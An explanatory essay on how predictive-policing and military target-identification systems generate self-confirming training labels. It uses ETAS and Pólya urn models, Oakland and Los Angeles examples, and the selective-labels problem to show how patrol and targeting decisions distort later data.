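# Self-confirming training labels: feedback loops in predictive policing and military target identification

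## How a system's past actions become its training labels

Predictive policing uses statistical models to forecast where crime will occur, or who will be involved in it, so that police can act beforehand. Armed forces use related software to identify people, objects and places as possible targets. Both depend on records of past events, and the organisation that acts on the predictions writes many of those records. When the model is retrained on them, its earlier output affects its later output, creating a feedback loop.

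Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, with the same amount of crime, and an officer patrolling either one records an incident every second shift. Last month's file, by chance, has 11 incidents from A and 10 from B. A model ranks the districts by recorded incidents, and the police department sends its only patrol to the top one, A. After thirty days, the officer has added 15 incidents from A and none from B, where nobody patrolled. The department then retrains the model on the enlarged file, which has 26 incidents from A and 10 from B. The model ranks A first again, so the department sends the patrol back there.

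A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as "crime occurred here" or "this person was a combatant". Ground truth is what actually happened, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Retraining means fitting the model again after new records arrive. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, divide police records into discovered incidents, which officers observe because the department sent them to a place, and reported incidents, which the public brings to the police, for instance through an emergency call.

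All 15 new records in the example are discovered incidents. They are also self-confirming labels, because they agree with an earlier prediction and acting on that prediction helped to produce or record them. Such labels can be accurate, and the officer did see 15 incidents, but the model makes an error when it compares A with B as though both had been searched equally. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's summary of a simulation of drug policing in Oakland, describes what a model learns from such records as "patterns not about crime, per se, but about how police record crime". *FairSense* (2025), a study of long-term fairness in automated systems, includes this difference between crime and recorded crime in its simulated city. One function generates the day's incidents and another determines which are discovered, with a higher probability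 for those near a predicted hotspot.

### Place-based policing and the ETAS model

The best-documented policing system forecasts places. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe a model borrowed from seismology, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence or ETAS model, which also underlies the commercial product PredPol. Its premise is that a crime, like an earthquake, temporarily raises the chance of another one nearby. The software divided the police area into squares of 150 by 150 metres and computed an intensity for each:

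λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − t_i))

- λ(t) is the expected rate of recorded crime in the square at time t.
- μ is the square's steady background rate, which the software estimates from past records. A square with many recorded crimes over the previous 365 days gets a high μ.
- Σ adds up one term for every earlier recorded crime in the square, and t_i is the time of crime number i.
- θ is the average number of follow-on crimes that one crime sets off. As long as it is below 1, each chain of follow-on crimes eventually dies out.
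- ω is the speed at which the extra risk fades.
- exp(−ω(t − t_i)) equals 1 at the moment of the earlier crime and shrinks towards 0 as time passes.

With invented values of θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 per day, a burglary adds 0.03 expected crimes per day to its square immediately afterwards, about 0.015 a week later and 0.0015 after a month. Over all later time, it adds a total of 0.3 expected crimes, which is θ.

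The software estimates μ, θ and ω together. It starts from a guess and calculates, for each recorded crime, the probability that the crime belongs to the background and the probability that it followed from a particular earlier crime. It then recalculates the three parameters from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the values settle. In the Los Angeles trials, the software ran these calculations every day at 4 a.m., and officers received a map of the twenty squares with the highest intensity.

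One extra record therefore raises the aftershock term at once, and it can also raise μ for as long as it stays within the 365-day window. The formula does not represent where officers were. Mohler and colleagues note that police intervention may cut a chain of crimes short, and that this is "unaccounted for by the model". Leaving out the observers' locations does little harm for earthquakes. An earthquake enters the record wherever it strikes because "you have seismographs everywhere", an observation published by Haskins and quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). A police force has no equivalent coverage, so Ensign and colleagues conclude that PredPol in essence predicts where someone will report or discover an incident, which may differ from where crime will happen.

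How much this matters depends on which records the system uses. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, object that most place-based systems use crimes that victims report, such as burglary and robbery. They argue that if such a system reinforces itself, it sends police towards the places from which people call for help. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) likewise points out that arrests are only one of several sources that current patrol software uses. This is a good objection to the claim that every crime-forecasting tool behaves like districts A and B, but reported incidents are still not a neutral measure. Deeks (2018), in *Predicting Enemies*, a law review article on military uses of such algorithms, observes that people report crime where they believe the police will do something about it,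 and patrols may well influence that belief. Drug offences, which seldom have a victim to report them, come closest to the pure loop, while burglary and car theft, the targets of the Los Angeles trials, are much further from it.

### Target identification and pattern-of-life analysis

A target-identification system is software that nominates people, objects or places as possible military targets. Pattern-of-life analysis infers who someone is from movements, contacts and routines observed over time. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, place both within a targeting cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, attacking, and assessing the results. In the second phase, software may flag a person because data on his behaviour correlate with data on other suspected targets. A human then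 decides whether to act, which distinguishes this kind of decision support from an autonomous weapon.

A burglary label usually begins with a householder who found a broken window, but the label on a suspected fighter may begin with an analyst's judgement. A model that matches new people to old suspects will reproduce that judgement even if no one ever checked it. Deeks contrasts this with bail decisions in New York, where researchers could train an algorithm on more than 500,000 defendants and test it on another 200,000, knowing in each case whether the police had arrested the person again. A military operating abroad has no comparable data. In her view, the best it can probably do is collect data on people it has detained, or has released and managed to track.

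AI can also assist in the fourth phase by informing battle damage assessment, the military's own account of what a strike hit and whom it killed. A feedback loop like the one in policing forms only if those assessments, or the nominations themselves, become training labels for the model.

Deeks compares military operations with policing but notes the limits of the comparison. Both try to locate people or places that pose a threat, using past behaviour and associations. However, police patrols aim to deter, while a military operation may aim to capture or kill, and the two operate under different law.

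### Four ways an action shapes a label

Past actions select which cases anyone sees. In the example of districts A and B, police record crime where they patrol. In targeting, Blanchard and Bruun note that software that ranks potential targets influences which ones the user sees and focuses on. People far down the list may never be labelled, and their absence from the file looks the same as innocence or irrelevance. Military data can be selective even without a ranking. Deeks cites a team in Iraq that tried to analyse roadside bombs and found that those that exploded left less information than those that failed, so the Americans knew most about the least effective weapons.

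An action changes how closely people scrutinise a case. Brantingham and colleagues relay the concern that officers may become more alert when they know they are inside a prediction box, and so act against someone they would have ignored two streets away. In military use, a flag can likewise mark someone for further analysis; Deeks imagines green, yellow and red designations for homes or individuals in a city. Extra scrutiny produces extra evidence, even about harmless people. If each check of an innocent man's calls and movements has a 1 per cent chance of finding something that looks incriminating, ten independent checks have a chance of just under 10 per cent, and a hundred have a 63 per cent chance. Unless the analyst accounts for the number of checks, the flagged man will look more dangerous than his unflagged neighbour.

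An action influences how someone classifies an ambiguous outcome. Police contacts leave a lot of room for this. Brantingham and colleagues cite figures showing that the Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public in an average year, of which about 24,000, or 1.6 per cent, are arrests. The rest may end in a warning, an instruction to move on or a brief detention. If the training label is "arrest", it depends on an officer's discretion, and a high-risk forecast could lead the officer to make an arrest in a borderline case.

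In targeting, the ambiguous case is a person near a nominated target whose role is unknown. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, warn that age or gender may serve as a proxy for combatant status, and that users tend to trust a system's output as objective. Together, these tendencies could lead an analyst to record a young man as a fighter partly because the system had already flagged him or his companions. This is an inference about a possible mechanism and does not establish how often it occurs.

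*Changing the world.* An action can change what the model is meant to predict. If a patrol deters a burglary, no crime is recorded and a correct forecast looks like a mistake. In one Los Angeles division, the ETAS squares captured 4.7 per cent of crimes on days when officers did not receive them and 3.9 per cent on days when they did. The difference is consistent with deterrence, but the figures come from 46 and 38 crimes, so it could easily be chance. Deterrence counteracts the other three mechanisms because it removes labels from the places the model ranked highest, and a retrained model may then send the patrol elsewhere.

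Enemies in war also adapt, so labels from past operations may describe habits they have dropped. Deeks expects that useful military algorithms would have to anticipate how an enemy changes its methods in response to American operations. Unlike a patrol, a lethal strike also rules out any later conduct that could count against the prediction that the target was a fighter, so the label rests on whatever the military concluded at the time. A defendant on bail, by contrast, can refute a forecast by staying out of trouble.

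*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and offers another way to sort loops, by the part of the system that a decision alters. Selection corresponds to its ML model feedback loop, in which a decision affects which new examples enter the training data. Scrutiny and classification come closest to its outcome feedback loop, in which the decision affects the measured result. Deterrence and enemy adaptation fall under its individual feedback loop, in which the underlying behaviour changes. These distinctions help in choosing a remedy. Sending patrols to neglected districts will fill in missing records, but adding records will not correct a file in which analysts have entered civilians as combatants.

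### Inherited bias and feedback

A feedback loop arises when the output of a system in use affects its later training labels. Labels may also be skewed before the model exists, so skew alone does not prove that there is a loop. Deeks gives the example of police who arrest African-American men at a higher rate than others engaged in the same activities. An algorithm trained on those arrests will overstate these men's risk of reoffending from its first day of use. In a military example from Blanchard and Bruun's 2024 paper, a data set may accurately record which terrorist cells a state has targeted in a region and still be biased, if the state had watched some groups more closely than others and so targeted them more often.

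Data can be biased without a feedback loop of the selection kind. Suppose the old file is skewed, with 20 incidents from district A and 10 from district B, but all new records come from residents, who report 15 incidents a month in each district regardless of patrols. After a year the totals are 200 and 190, and A's share has dropped from 67 to 51 per cent. If residents of A instead report twice as readily as residents of B, so that 20 and 10 new records arrive each month, A's share stays at 67 per cent indefinitely. The old bias persists but does not grow. By the test that Pagan and colleagues set out, neither case contains a selection loop, because the new examples enter the data independently of the decision.

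The original example starts with an unbiased file of 11 incidents from district A and 10 from district B, a difference due to chance. After a year of patrols that follow the ranking, the file holds 191 incidents from A and 10 from B. Ensign and colleagues use a mathematical model of two districts with equal crime rates to prove that a less crude rule, choosing each day's district at random in proportion to past records, does not remove the problem.

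Feedback loops can widen a disparity or correct an error. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups, in which people who received no recommendation left and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed. One group shrank from 504 users to 89, although it had started with half the places. In another of their simulations, the system at first underestimated one group's interest in an item, and feedback from users' behaviour eliminated the error. The researchers invented the users and chose the rules, so the simulations show that both effects are possible but provide little evidence of how often they occur.

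A feedback loop does not have to push in the direction that past discrimination would suggest. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which modelled Baltimore, found that feedback concentrated patrols, but when the simulation used all crime records, most scenarios drifted towards giving White neighbourhoods more officers relative to their share of crime. Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighbourhood, was the only one that the algorithms commonly over-policed on those records.

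Label contamination is the share of training labels that are wrong or unrepresentative because of the system's own earlier actions. It excludes errors inherited from the historical data. A police department can have either problem or both, and they need different remedies. Cleaning the historical data corrects inherited bias but does not stop a feedback loop, which will start to distort the cleaned data with the next day's patrol.

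## Urn models of patrol and recorded crime

Ensign and colleagues used a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, for their proof about patrols drawn in proportion to past records. How far such patrols stray from the true distribution of crime depends on whether crime rates differ between areas and on how many incidents the public reports. In some cases, this drift takes centuries.

The original urn holds one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the scheme in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease. In *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, Renlund (2010) explains it with a doctor whose first patient of the day has a one in two chance of being infected. If that patient is infected, the chance for the next one rises to two in three. In the policing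 version, each ball is a recorded incident, and its colour represents the district where it took place.

### The model and its assumptions

Each morning the department draws a ball from an urn, and its only officer spends the day in the district that the ball's colour represents. The department puts the ball back and, if the officer discovers an incident, adds another of the same colour. Ensign and colleagues judge the result by whether each district's share of patrols matches its share of crime.

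The basic model rests on these assumptions:

- There are two districts, A and B, and one officer, who visits one of them each day.
- The chance of a visit to a district equals its share of the recorded incidents.
- The department keeps only a count for each district and ignores the type, time and exact place of an incident.
- The officer discovers incidents at the district's true crime rate, written λ_A or λ_B, and is equally observant in both places.
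- Crime rates stay constant and do not respond to patrols.
- The public reports nothing, so every new record is a discovered incident.
- Records stay in the file for good.

Most of these assumptions are favorable to the police. The officer in the model has no prejudices and fabricates nothing, so any distortion must come from the choice of where to patrol.

### Equal crime rates

Suppose first that A and B have the same crime rate. Days without a discovery leave the urn unchanged and can be ignored, which leaves the original Pólya urn. The share of patrols going to A then settles down, but at a value that chance determines. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the classical theorem: the final share x is a random draw from a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

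x^(a−1) · (1−x)^(b−1)

where a and b are the numbers of balls that A and B had at the start. With one ball each, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

If many identical cities all start with 11 records from A and 10 from B, their final patrol shares for A average 52.4 per cent, and the middle 95 per cent of them range from about 32 to 73 per cent. The correct share is 50 per cent in every city. If the cities start with 1,100 and 1,000 records instead, the range narrows to between about 50 and 55 per cent. More starting records make the outcome more predictable but not more accurate. If years of heavier patrolling had left 2,000 records from A and 1,000 from B, A's share would settle close to two thirds, and the inherited bias would last indefinitely.

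One proof of the theorem uses the fact that the probability of a sequence of records depends on how many each district has, not on their order. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the chance of recording A, A, B in that order is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or one in twelve. The chance of B, A, A is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also one in twelve. By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, such a sequence behaves exactly like tosses of a coin whose bias someone picked at random before the first toss. That bias follows the Beta distribution.

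If a city's urn happens to settle at 65 per cent, its list of records looks just like the list from a city where 65 per cent of crime really happens in A and residents report all of it. An auditor using only the sequence of districts therefore cannot tell which city the list came from.

A second argument shows why the share has no tendency to return to one half. If A has 11 of 21 records, the next record raises its share to 12/22 with probability 11/21 or lowers it to 11/22 with probability 10/21. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 11/21, so the share does not move on average. New records also shift the share less and less as the file grows.

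### Unequal crime rates

Ensign and colleagues give the example of a city where the officer discovers an incident on 11 per cent of days in district A and on 10 per cent in district B. A should get 52.4 per cent of patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them, with probability one.

The reason is that A's small advantage counts twice. Suppose patrols are divided correctly, with 52.4 per cent going to A. Each visit to A also produces slightly more records on average than a visit to B, so 54.8 per cent of the new records come from A. These records raise A's share of the file, which raises its share of patrols, and the cycle repeats from that higher share.

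Renlund's method turns this into a proof. Let x be A's share of the file. On an average day, A gains xλ_A records and the whole file gains xλ_A + (1−x)λ_B. To keep its share unchanged, A would need a fraction x of the total gain. Subtracting that from what A actually gains leaves the drift:

f(x) = (λ_A − λ_B) · x · (1−x)

The drift is zero when A's share x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. Renlund shows that the share in an urn of this kind must settle at a point where the drift is zero, and cannot settle at a point from which the drift pushes it away. This rules out x = 0, so the share must settle at x = 1. When the crime rates are equal, the drift is zero for every x, so the share can settle anywhere.

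The two results describe different errors. If the districts have equal crime rates, the starting records influence the outcome forever. That influence eventually disappears if A has more crime, and patrols concentrate there even if A started with one record against B's thousand. The paper's abstract describes police returning to the same neighbourhoods "regardless of the true crime rate", which fits the equal-rate case well. In the unequal case, the theorem shows that patrols go to the district with more crime, but far too often.

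### How long the runaway takes

The theorem describes a limit and gives no speed. A derivation from average growth supplies one, using a device that Pemantle traces to Athreya and Karlin. Give every ball its own clock, which rings at random, on average once per unit of time t, and treat each ring as a draw. Every ball is equally likely to ring next, so the order of draws is the same as in the urn. The two colours now grow independently of each other. From ten balls each, the average counts are

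A: 10 · exp(0.11t)  B: 10 · exp(0.10t)

One unit of t covers more patrol days as the number of balls grows, so t is not calendar time. At t = 77.4 the file holds about 73,000 records, about 68 per cent of them from A. Collecting them would take about 684,000 patrol days, or nearly 1,900 years at one patrol a day.

The speed depends heavily on the gap between the crime rates. The same calculation, again from ten balls each, gives the size of the file at which A reaches 90 per cent of patrols:

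| Discovery rates in A and B | Correct share for A | Records when A reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11% and 10% | 52.4% | about 350 billion |
| 12% and 10% | 54.5% | about 5.9 million |
| 15% and 10% | 60.0% | about 8,100 |
| 20% and 10% | 66.7% | about 900 |

In the last row, the single officer would need about 13 years. The process slows in proportion to the size of the starting file, so with a thousand balls each, the 900 records become 90,000.

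These are averages, and single runs differ. Janson (2024), in *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns*, proves that the count of the slower colour grows as a power of the number of draws, n, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the two rates. For rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the exponent is 10/11, so once B's share is small, halving it takes about two thousand times as many records. Janson also shows that chance in the early draws multiplies each colour's count by a random factor whose effect is permanent. If each colour starts with ten balls, these factors vary enough that B would still be ahead after 73,000 records in roughly one run in twenty, despite having less crime.

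For a department that keeps every record and faces a small difference in crime, the theorem's limit is therefore irrelevant on any realistic timescale. Chance and its initial records will shape its patrols instead. Discarding old records speeds up the runaway, although it sounds like a remedy for inherited bias. The Los Angeles trials, for example, calculated the background rate from a 365-day window. Suppose that patrol shares follow the incidents discovered in the past year. Those records reflect where officers went about six months earlier, on average, and each visit to A yielded 1.1 times as many incidents as a visit to B. The ratio of A's patrols to B's therefore grows by about a tenth every six months. On this estimate, A's share of patrols rises from half to 90 per cent in roughly twelve years, however many officers the department has.

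### Adding incidents that the public reports

Ensign and colleagues then let residents report incidents in both districts every day, wherever the officer happens to be. Let w be the weight of a discovered incident and 1−w the weight of a reported one, and let both kinds arrive at the district's true crime rate. The average additions to the urn are:

| The officer visits | Added to A | Added to B |
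|---|---|---|
| A | wλ_A + (1−w)λ_A | (1−w)λ_B |
| B | (1−w)λ_A | wλ_B + (1−w)λ_B |

If a share x of patrols goes to A, then A gains wxλ_A + (1−w)λ_A per day on average, and B gains w(1−x)λ_B + (1−w)λ_B. The share stops moving when A's part of the total gain equals x. Writing out that condition and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

w(λ_A − λ_B)x² + (λ_A + λ_B − 2wλ_A)x − (1−w)λ_A = 0

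As long as reported incidents have some weight, the left side is negative at x = 0 and positive at x = 1, and there is exactly one solution between 0 and 1. Both districts now gain records in every round, and Pemantle gives a theorem that the share in such urns always converges to this solution, whatever the file held at the start.

Ensign and colleagues use estimated drug-crime rates of 3.69 and 2.82 for two regions of Oakland. The correct share for the first region is therefore 3.69/6.51, or 56.7 per cent.

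| Weight of discovered incidents (w) | Long-run patrol share of the first region |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.75 | 65.7% |
| 0.9 | 77.6% |
| 0.99 | 96.9% |
| 1 | 100% |

Reported incidents thus prevent a complete runaway, but some excess remains for every weight above zero. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) note in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* that, if reports accurately reflect crime, the excess in this model vanishes only when the districts have equal crime rates or the department ignores discovered incidents.

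For ordinary crime, the realistic weight of discovered incidents is probably low. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, cite figures that attribute around 80 per cent of the crimes that reach the police to reports from victims or witnesses, and about 6 per cent to officers on the scene. If discovered incidents made up 6 per cent of the data and the Oakland rates applied, the equation would give 57.1 per cent, less than half a percentage point too high. This supports Brantingham and colleagues' objection about systems that use victims' reports, though not for drug offences.

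The mixed urn can also take a long time to correct inaccurate starting shares. Pemantle notes that, counterintuitively, the shares still converge to one half even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. This convergence is extremely slow. If two districts have equal crime and discovered incidents are weighted at nine tenths, the file must grow about 45-fold before the average error halves, compared with less than threefold at a weight of one half.

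### The urn with Oakland's records

Ensign and colleagues also simulated the basic urn, with starting counts from the Oakland drug records that Lum and Isaac had used in an earlier simulation. Three of the regions began with 609, 379 and 7 balls. Because the urn has only two colours, they compared regions in pairs. They simulated 1,000 days and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. They gave every ball a 1 per cent chance of leaving the urn in each round, so that old records gradually lost influence, and they report similar results without this feature.

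The simulated urns produced the runaway feedback loop. When the urn starts with 609 balls for the first region and 379 for the second, the first region initially receives 61.6 per cent of patrols, already five points above its correct share. When it starts with 609 and 7, an officer initially visits the second region about once in 88 days, so the department has almost no chance to discover that its records understate crime there.

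For the first pair, where a visit yields 3.69 incidents in one region and 2.82 in the other, the average-growth calculation suggests that the first region's share rises to about 70 per cent after 1,000 days if all records stay in the urn, and to about 94 per cent if 1 per cent of them leave each round. Both versions move away from 56.7 per cent, the first region's share of the combined yield, but the version that removes records does so much faster. The same paper proposes correcting this by dropping some discovered incidents before they enter the urn.

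These runs confirm that the mathematical result holds from realistic starting counts. They are not evidence of what Oakland's police did, because the patrol rule, the constant crime rates and the perfectly observant officer are all assumptions of the model.

### What the urn leaves out

Patrols in the urn model never prevent crime, but some other models include deterrence. *Examining the Modeling Framework of Crime Hotspot Models in Predictive Policing* (2021) describes one in which a deterrence function converts the number of officers at a place into a factor between 0 and 1 that scales down the crime there. In that model, a small police force makes hotspots less intense but larger.

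If the Oakland rates apply, only reported incidents count, and a patrol prevents a third of the crime in the region it visits, the first region's share settles at 55.6 per cent, slightly below the correct value for crime without patrols. Estimates of how much patrols reduce crime vary between trials. Akpinar and colleagues cite one in Pittsburgh that found a 34 per cent drop in serious violent crime in temporary hotspots, and one in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence of a reduction. Officers in Pittsburgh made only four arrests during 20,000 hotspot patrols. Officers also record incidents other than arrests, but such a low number casts doubt on the urn model's assumption that a patrol routinely produces new data.

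Patrols may also displace crime. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of crime policy in Bolivia, allows hotspot policing to push some crime into places without extra patrols. Residents' reports from those places would then bring officers there. The Pittsburgh trial found no such displacement to nearby areas.

Real departments divide a city into hundreds or thousands of areas and have more than one patrol. The urn theorems extend to any finite number of colours, each representing a district. Janson's results imply that if one district has the highest crime rate, its share of patrols tends to 100 per cent, and that if all rates are equal, the split again depends on chance and the starting records. With 100 districts that have equal crime rates and one starting record each, the district with the most patrols gets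 about 5.2 per cent of them on average, five times an equal share, and the district with the fewest gets about 0.01 per cent. The theorems do not cover departments that send officers only to the twenty highest-ranked squares, as in Los Angeles, a rule that concentrates patrols more than the urn does.

**Unequal reporting.** In the mixed urn, residents' reports count as an accurate measure of crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite the US victimisation survey for 2018, in which victims had told the police about 63 per cent of robberies but only 25 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults. If reporting also differs between districts, the district with more crime can have fewer reports. Suppose residents report 40 per cent of incidents in the first Oakland region and 60 per cent in the second. An urn that uses only reported incidents would settle at 46.6 per cent for the first region, even though that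 region has more crime. The error comes from unequal reporting rather than patrol decisions, and giving more weight to reported incidents makes it worse.

Policing can nevertheless influence reporting. According to research cited in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025), residents' willingness to report crime depends more on whether they see the police as just and legitimate than on whether they see them as effective. The Bolivian simulation therefore makes the probability of a report depend on trust in institutions, so recorded crime can rise after a reform while actual crime stays the same. Patrols that alienate a district could reduce its reports and later its patrols, while patrols that win trust could increase both, but the urn model includes neither effect.

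**False records.** In the urn model, the officer records only real incidents. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, argue that police in numerous American jurisdictions built predictive systems on data from periods of documented flawed, racially biased and sometimes unlawful policing. Brantingham's *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* tested how much false and missing records affect a fitted crime model. According to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, the test added or removed between 2 and 20 per cent of the records. Adding 10 per cent shifted the model's parameters by more than one standard deviation, while removals had to be substantial to have a comparable effect. The test did not follow patrols through repeated retraining.

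In an urn model, a false record attracts patrols as effectively as a true one. Adding five invented incidents to A's original 11, while B stays at 10, raises A's expected share of patrols from 52.4 to 61.5 per cent. The increase is permanent if the two crime rates are equal. In the mixed urn, a single batch of false records eventually loses its influence, but a steady supply continues to affect patrols. Suppose that both districts have a discovery rate of 10 per cent and that nobody reports anything. If an officer also records a non-existent incident in A on one day in a hundred, A's apparent rate rises to 11 per cent, and in the long run A receives every patrol.

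## What can be learned when outcomes are seen only where the system acted

In the urn model, a department that keeps sending its officer to district A gradually stops learning about district B. The same problem arises wherever an organisation sees an outcome only after it has acted. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer learns about a candidate's skills only after hiring them.

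Selective labels are outcomes that an organisation knows only for the cases on which someone chose to act. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail, where a court sees whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases him. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises because doctors confirm a disease only in patients they select for a definitive test.

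Selective labels also make it hard to compare an algorithm with the people it might replace. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) asked whether an algorithm could improve on judges' bail decisions, but the data did not show what jailed defendants would have done if free. They relied partly on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. Their simulation suggests that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8 per cent without changing the jailing rate, or cut the jail population by 42.0 per cent without increasing crime. A police department whose officers all follow one ranking lacks this variation between decision-makers.

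### The range that the records leave open

Suppose a model ranks 1,000 people by how likely they are to be carrying an illegal weapon. Police check the top 100 and find that 60 of them have one. The hit rate, meaning the share of checks that find a weapon, is 60 per cent. The records don't show how many of the other 900 people have a weapon, so the rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6 per cent (if none of the 900 do) to 96 per cent (if all of them do).

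If police check a share s of the population and have a hit rate of h, the rate for the whole population lies between sh and sh + (1 − s). The width of this range is 1 − s, the share of people they did not check.

Suppose a model selects 100 of 1,000 people for police to search, and 60 of them are armed. The 60 per cent hit rate is weak evidence that the model is good unless we also know how many of the other 900 people are armed. The searches found every armed person if none of the 900 are armed, but only one in sixteen if all of them are. In the second case, police would have done better by choosing 100 people at random, which would have produced 96 hits on average.

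Checking more highly ranked people gives a more precise hit rate for that group but no information about everyone else. With 100 checks, the margin of error on the hit rate is about ten percentage points either way. If police instead check the top 100,000 of a million people and find 60,000 weapons, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points, but the rate across all million people can still lie anywhere from 6 to 96 per cent because the other 900,000 were not checked.

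The missing outcomes can even determine which of two models is better. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) describes a population in which a quarter of people have an observed label, and half of those labels are positive. One model predicts that everyone is negative and the other that everyone is positive, so each is wrong on half of the observed cases. If all the hidden labels are negative, then in the half of cases where each model does worst, the first is wrong 25 per cent of the time and the second 100 per cent. If all the hidden labels are positive, these figures swap, but the observed records are the same.

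### Assumptions that narrow the range

Narrowing the range requires either assumptions about the unchecked people or outcomes for some of them. The table applies several assumptions to the weapons example.

| Assumption about the 900 unchecked people | Possible overall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 96% |
| They carry weapons no more often than the checked people | 6% to 60% |
| Their odds of carrying one differ from the checked people's by a factor of at most 10 | 18% to 90% |
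| Their odds differ by a factor of at most 3 | 36% to 80% |
| The rate is 40% at the cut-off and changes by at most 5 points per 100 places in the ranking | 22% to 62% |
| They carry weapons exactly as often as the checked people | 60% |

Assuming that unchecked people carry weapons no more often than checked people takes for granted that the ranking works, which is usually what an evaluation is meant to establish.

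The limits on odds come from Mansouri's method. Among the checked people, the odds of carrying a weapon are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A factor of 3 allows odds between 0.5 and 4.5 among the rest, so between 33 and 82 per cent of them carry one. An analyst has to justify the factor from outside knowledge. Mansouri applies the factor to people with the same recorded characteristics, some checked and some not, and requires everyone to have had some chance of a check. A strict cut-off at the hundredth place breaks that requirement. The table applies one factor to the whole list, so it makes a stronger assumption than Mansouri does.

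Another approach assumes that similar people have similar outcomes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, use this assumption to set limits on the repayment rate of rejected loan applicants, which widen the further an applicant is from the nearest accepted one. They point out that the speed at which the repayment rate changes beyond the cut-off cannot be estimated from accepted applicants alone.

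To get a single figure instead of a range, analysts commonly assume that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same outcomes on average, whether or not anyone checked them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) combines this assumption with the requirement that every kind of case has a chance of being observed. The assumption fails if a judge or officer acts on something that is not in the file, such as a defendant's manner in court. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even without such hidden information. They propose adding labels where experts consistently make the same decision. This helps if the experts are right, but the added labels will repeat any mistaken belief the experts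 share.

Recovering some of the missing outcomes narrows the range without a new assumption. In experiments on loans with known repayments, Mansouri hid some of the labels and then recovered about 16 per cent of them. Recovering the labels that mattered most to the loss estimate removed a median of 61 per cent of the ambiguity, compared with 16 per cent for labels chosen at random. However, the main reason to take a random sample is to draw conclusions about the cases that stay hidden, and the calculation does not use the sample in this way.

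### One-sided feedback

Police learn that the model was wrong when they search someone and find no weapon, but not when it ranks an armed man too low for them to search him. This is one-sided feedback, which Pagan and colleagues call limited or partial feedback.

A system that sees outcomes only where it acted corrects its overestimates but preserves its underestimates. Suppose half the residents in each of a city's two areas, north and south, carry weapons, and the model starts with estimates of 60 per cent for the north and 40 per cent for the south. Police search residents only in areas with an estimate above 45 per cent. Searches in the north soon bring its estimate down to 50 per cent, but the estimate for the south stays at 40 per cent indefinitely because police never search anyone there.

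In bail decisions, the pattern is reversed. A judge may learn that a released defendant was dangerous, but will not learn that a jailed defendant was harmless. In both settings, mistakes are visible only when they follow from the action that reveals the outcome.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that one-sided feedback can drive a model as far from the correct one as its range of settings allows. In their example, every label is positive, as if every loan applicant would repay. A very simple model must give two types of applicant opposite scores, so raising one type's estimated chance of repayment lowers the other's. Trained on everyone, the model gives both types 50 per cent and accepts them all. Suppose the bank instead starts with a model that slightly favours the type to which 10 per cent of applicants belong. The bank accepts only that type, they all repay, and retraining on their records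 pushes their score as high as it can go. The bank then rejects 90 per cent of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, and its records contain no defaults. A more flexible model would not have to lower the rejected type's score, but it would still have no data on them.

### When false alarms are invisible too

A search for a weapon shows immediately whether the person has one, but other actions provide no such check. If police wrongly list a man as a gang associate because a model flagged him, later events may never reveal the mistake.

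If everyone the model flagged is recorded as a hit unless found to be a false alarm, worse checking makes the model look more accurate. If h is the true hit rate and c is the chance that a false alarm is discovered, the recorded hit rate is 1 − c(1 − h). With a true rate of 60 per cent, the recorded rate is 60 per cent if every false alarm is discovered, 80 per cent if half are, and 100 per cent if none are.

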